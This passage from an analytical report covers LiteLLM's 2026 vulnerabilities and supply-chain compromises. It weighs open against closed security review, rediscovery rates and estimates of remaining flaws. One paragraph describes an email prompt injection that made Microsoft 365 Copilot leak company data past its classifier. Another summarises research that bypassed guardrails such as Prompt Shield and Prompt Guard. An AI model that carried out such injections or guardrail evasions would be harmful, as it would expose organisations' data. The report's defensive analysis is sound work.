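| **CVE-2026-35029**, any user could change the configuration | Before 1.83.0 | Lakera, unsolicited report | 30 March | Early April | – |
| **Password hashes** | Before 1.83.0 | A GitHub user, then iO Digital, unsolicited reports | 30 March | 3 April | – |
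| **CVE-2026-40217**, the guardrail sandbox | Before 1.83.10 | X41 D-Sec and Obsidian, unsolicited reports | 22 April | 10 April | Attempts from 15 April |
| **CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102**, the rest of Obsidian's chain | Before 1.83.14 | Obsidian, unsolicited report | 25 April | 11 June | – |
| **CVE-2026-42208**, the database flaw | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | Tencent's YunDing Security Lab, bounty | 19 April | 20 April | Attempt on 26 April |
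| **CVE-2026-42271**, commands run through the tool-server test | Before 1.83.7 | Unclear | 19 April | Late April | By June |
| **CVE-2026-59822**, access to tool connections without a valid key | Before 1.84.0 | Wiz, unsolicited report | May | 9 September | – |
| **October package compromise** | 1.107.0 | Attackers | Removed 21 October | 21 October | 21 October |

Press reports credit Check Point with CVE-2026-35029 because it owns Lakera. Infosecurity Magazine gave a later release for the fix for that flaw than Dholakia and Jaffer do. The two companies credited with CVE-2026-40217 found different ways to exploit the same feature. The dates for CVE-2026-42271 come from LiteLLM's post about a closely related flaw that the security company OX had published on 15 April. LiteLLM's posts usually give the release that removed a flaw but not the one that introduced it, so the age of most of the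 flaws is uncertain.

Excluding the two compromises, the table has eight entries. Five came from unsolicited reports, one from the hired audit and one from the bounty, and the source of the other is unclear. None came from the contest, partly because its organisers were still withholding details of the winning bugs when they wrote about the event. Two more outsiders, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, reported another serious flaw that could let strangers reach LiteLLM's management functions on certain installations. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0.

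On these figures, outsiders look far more productive than the hired auditors, but a count that LiteLLM published in May suggests the opposite. According to Dholakia and Jaffer's *May Townhall Updates*, the project patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks, and Veria's automated scanner had reported 78 (88%) of them.

Both counts can be right. Security companies publicise their own discoveries, while a hired auditor's finding may become one line in a changelog, so the table probably overstates the outsiders' share. The May count may understate their contribution because it gives no severities. Many of the scanner's 78 findings could matter less than the single flaw reported through the bounty.

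The May figures also don't cleanly separate insiders from outsiders. In the same four weeks, LiteLLM fixed 58 of the security reports filed through GitHub, but only 11 of the 89 vulnerabilities came from sources other than Veria's scanner. Some of those 58 reports must therefore have come from Veria or described flaws that other people had also reported.

Closed review was also fast. Dholakia and Jaffer brought in Veria after the March incident and released the fix for CVE-2026-35030 on 30 March, so Veria took at most six days to find a critical flaw that no outsider had reported. Veria's scanner now also checks every proposed code change, so it can catch flaws before they reach customers and earlier than anyone testing a release could.

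### Who got there first

Attackers are known to have targeted three of the code flaws in the table: the guardrail sandbox, the database flaw and the tool-server test. A researcher had reported each of the first two before its first known attack. LiteLLM had released a fix for the third well before CISA listed it as exploited. In the two package compromises, the attackers acted before researchers or maintainers did.

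That pattern fits what outside testers could examine, since the bounty's rules barred them from LiteLLM's release system. The malicious release in October shows how hard it would have been to judge that system from outside. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to three stolen GitHub tokens. LiteLLM required one engineer to approve a release that another had started, but according to Help Net Security, the attacker controlled both engineers' accounts and used a third account to delete records of the work.

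*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz that people downloaded the package about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

Researchers found the guardrail sandbox flaw first, but attempts to exploit it began before LiteLLM had fully repaired it. Obsidian Security reported its part of the problem on 19 February, and LiteLLM merged a partial repair five days later. Obsidian then waited six weeks for a reply when it asked whether its report had arrived. The CVE became public on 10 April, but the new sandbox didn't reach a stable release until 22 April, a week after the attempts on Zenity's decoy servers began. When those attempts began, the partial repair was already keeping ordinary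 users out of the guardrail functions.

The last fixes for Obsidian's chain came out 65 days after its report, compared with about three weeks at most for the database flaw. The bounty may not be the reason for the difference, because the database flaw needed one repair and Obsidian's chain needed several. LiteLLM had also rebuilt its release system and hired help between the two reports.

All three of the attacked code flaws in LiteLLM were public before their first known attacks. Researchers may have found the flaws before attackers did, or their announcements may have told attackers where to look. LiteLLM's history can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what attackers would have found in a year without announcements. There is also no gateway with the same code and customers that only its own staff could inspect, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

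### What larger studies found

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its attention to security. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version where it first appeared.

Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study began. These original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, even in a project whose developers deliberately searched their code for them. Reports of them became less frequent over the years, which suggests that scrutiny was slowly removing them. This decline is good evidence that patient review of public code improves it. The study didn't compare the project with a closed system, so it can't show that openness sped up the improvement.

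A long list of contributors doesn't necessarily mean that a gateway's code has been thoroughly inspected. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) compared known vulnerabilities in a version of the Linux kernel with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. The extra developers didn't necessarily cause the flaws, since complicated files may attract both more developers and more mistakes.

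Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used open-source and closed-source programs and found no significant difference in how severe the flaws were or how well the vendors patched them. The vendor's policies seemed to matter more than whether the code was public. However, a closed-source vendor can fix a flaw its own staff found without telling anyone, and such flaws never enter the data.

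The ages of flaws also vary widely among open projects. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long vulnerabilities had lasted in 11 of them. The average was about four years overall, but ranged from about two in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption software OpenSSL. Part of the difference reflects how quickly the code changes, because a project that constantly rewrites its code can't contain many very old flaws. This also applies to LiteLLM, which now issues a new minor version every week.

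Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws being fixed rose as the projects grew older. That average can rise because testers are clearing out old problems, so a maintainer who watched only that figure might wrongly conclude that scrutiny was getting worse.

Recent results from AI tools suggest that many flaws remained undiscovered after decades of open scrutiny. The curl team confirmed nearly as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in all the years of its bug bounty. The code had been public all along, so the difference was how much effort people and their tools could put into reading it.

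For the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in open-source programs and set automated systems to find and repair them. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws a program naturally contains, but the organisers knew which ones they had planted, so they could count how many of those the systems missed. A gateway project could test its auditors and volunteers in the same way on a private copy, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

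### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Heartbleed is often cited as evidence that open scrutiny doesn't always find serious flaws early. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, one of the most important programs on the internet, that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014, although anyone could have read the code during those two years.

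Few people were looking for flaws in OpenSSL, which had roughly one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although large companies depended on it. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the most popular secure websites had been vulnerable. They also searched stored network traffic for attacks made before the announcement and found no evidence of any. Open scrutiny took a long time to find the flaw, but researchers seem to have found it before attackers did.

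The xz backdoor was found much sooner. xz is a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, gained the maintainer's trust, and then hid code in it that could have given the attacker control of many servers. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced his discovery 34 days later, before the affected versions had reached most widely used Linux systems.

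Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, not while reviewing xz. He could trace the delay to its cause because the code was available to him. But the attacker had also got in through the project's openness, and its one tired maintainer had been glad of the help.

LiteLLM's March compromise resembles the xz case more than Heartbleed. In both, at least a key part of the malicious code was in the released package but not in the public repository, and it was discovered because a curious user noticed a machine behaving oddly, not through systematic review. A project can rely less on such luck by automatically checking that each published package matches the public code, but that wouldn't have caught the parts of the xz backdoor that Jia Tan had disguised as test files in the repository.

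### Flaws in closed gateways and guardrails

Closed products have serious flaws too, and outsiders find some of them. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. A stranger's email could make Copilot leak company data without an employee clicking anything, and the attack got past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect hidden instructions. Aim Labs had reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

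Microsoft repaired that flaw on its own servers, so every customer had the fix at once. This is an advantage over a gateway that thousands of organisations must upgrade themselves, but it comes from hosting, which a company can also offer with open code. LiteLLM's hosted customers, for example, had the fix for the management-function flaw before the company published its notice.

Flaws in hosted services are also harder to count, because a company that repairs its own service may see no reason to publish an advisory when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws of this kind only in 2024. A closed gateway with three public flaws may be safer than LiteLLM, or its owner may disclose fewer of the flaws it finds.

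*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) offers a more even comparison because the same researchers attacked every guardrail in the study. They tested six products that detect attempts to manipulate a model, including Microsoft's closed Prompt Shield and Meta's open Prompt Guard. Their methods got past both kinds, in some cases every time. They also showed that an attacker can study an open guardrail privately to learn which words matter most, then use this knowledge against a similar guardrail whose weights are secret.

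Contestants also broke into both open and closed AI products at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026. They targeted ten products, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). They succeeded against open ones such as LiteLLM, the model server Ollama and the database Chroma, and against closed ones such as the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. One team tried Oracle's closed AI database and failed.

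One failed attempt is weak evidence about the security of Oracle's database, and the contest can't show which kind of product is harder to break. Contestants choose targets they expect to beat, and they may spend a month on one and a weekend on another. Trend Micro points out that frequent updates, like the ones that kept breaking STAR Labs' attacks, make a product a less attractive target. That would favour frequently updated projects whether or not their code is public.

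### Whether someone else would have found the flaw

The value of finding a flaw depends on whether someone else would soon have found it. If attackers were about to find it, reporting and fixing it deprives them of an attack. If nobody else would have found it for 20 years, publishing it mainly helps attackers target servers that nobody has upgraded.

Rescorla, whose case against announcing flaws Anderson had reported, examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems over time in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He saw no clear sign that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling. With so many left, two people would rarely find the same one. Ozment and Schechter were partly answering him when they reported that OpenBSD's old flaws were becoming rarer.

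The case for announcing a flaw depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery, which is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves. Suppose that attackers who found a flaw secretly would break into 1,000 gateways before anyone noticed, while announcing it with a fix would lead to break-ins at 100 gateways whose operators upgrade too slowly. Announcing it would then lead to fewer break-ins on average if the rate of rediscovery is above 10%.

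In the RAND Corporation's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart used data on more than 200 secret exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and they found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted a long or short life.

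In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Among the Android vulnerabilities, 20% had a second discoverer within 90 days.

Part of the gap exists because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. The RAND exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, so those flaws may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to vendors, which include many that are easy to find. Neither figure gives the chance that an attacker would be the second finder.

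LiteLLM's experience in 2026 looks closer to the higher estimate. STAR Labs found the same weakness in the guardrail-testing function that X41 D-Sec then published. STAR Labs also found that users could change their own role, a flaw Obsidian had reported privately about two months earlier. Wiz and Obsidian appear to have found the same guardrail flaw, and one of the two successful contest entries against LiteLLM used known bugs.

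These collisions happened while several skilled teams were preparing for the same contest or studying the same popular target, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for gateways in general. But the figures from 2017 are probably now too low. Trend Micro reports that every contestant it spoke to had used language models in their work, and the flaws that different teams found in the coding tools were often similar. If attackers use the same models, leaving a flaw unfixed in the hope that nobody else will find it gets riskier every year.

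After the October incident, LiteLLM said it would release fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry first, because AI agents can turn a public patch into a guide for attackers. Users without access to that registry would get the fix later, with the advisory.

The risk this poses to everyone else again depends on rediscovery. LiteLLM's announcement gives no length for the private period. If it lasts two weeks and the rate of rediscovery is constant, RAND's figure implies about a 0.2% chance that an outsider would find and disclose the flaw in that time, and the Android figure implies about a 3.4% chance of a second discovery. Both chances are small for a single flaw, so a leak from one of the organisations with early access may be the greater danger.

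### Estimating how many flaws remain

Collisions have a practical use, because the overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another independently finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose an auditor finds 12 flaws in a gateway and a group of volunteers finds 10, with 4 in common. The volunteers found 4 of the auditor's 12, or one third. If they also found one third of all the flaws in the gateway, the total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves 12 that nobody has found.

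The estimate is sensitive to small changes. With 3 shared flaws instead of 4, it rises to 40. With 5, it falls to 24.

The estimate is also usually too low, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a gateway has 96 flaws, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any one of the 16 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding any one of the 80 hard ones. On average, each team will find 8 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, and the teams will share about 4.2, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 12 × 12 / 4.2, or about 34 flaws, which is about a third of the true number. The overlap on easy flaws makes the teams' coverage look more complete than it is.

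Teams that aren't independent cause the same error. If both use the same AI model or read the same past advisories, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will fall even though they have missed just as many. Dividing the work can cause the opposite error. An auditor who reads only the login code and volunteers who test only the tool connections will find almost none of the same flaws, so the formula will give an enormous estimate of how many remain.

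LiteLLM's record shows how unreliable the estimate can be. STAR Labs describes nine vulnerabilities, by its own count, and Obsidian's chain had three. Both teams clearly found the flaw that let users change their own role. If that is the only match, the estimated total is 9 × 3 / 1 = 27. But their guardrail flaws were also closely related, as were their flaws in key permissions. If all three count as matches, the estimate drops to nine, which would mean that STAR Labs had already found everything.

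Both answers are too low. Wiz and others later reported serious flaws that neither STAR Labs nor Obsidian had described, and LiteLLM patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks that spring. Many of those may have been minor, though, while the two teams were looking for flaws that would help them take over a server. The teams also studied different releases over several months, while the developers were introducing and fixing flaws.

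A maintainer who wants a more useful estimate can have two teams test the same release independently, with different tools, and decide beforehand when two reports count as the same flaw. Estimating serious flaws separately from minor ones also helps, because a large overlap in trivial findings can hide a small overlap in serious ones. Even then, the maintainer should treat the estimate as a minimum.
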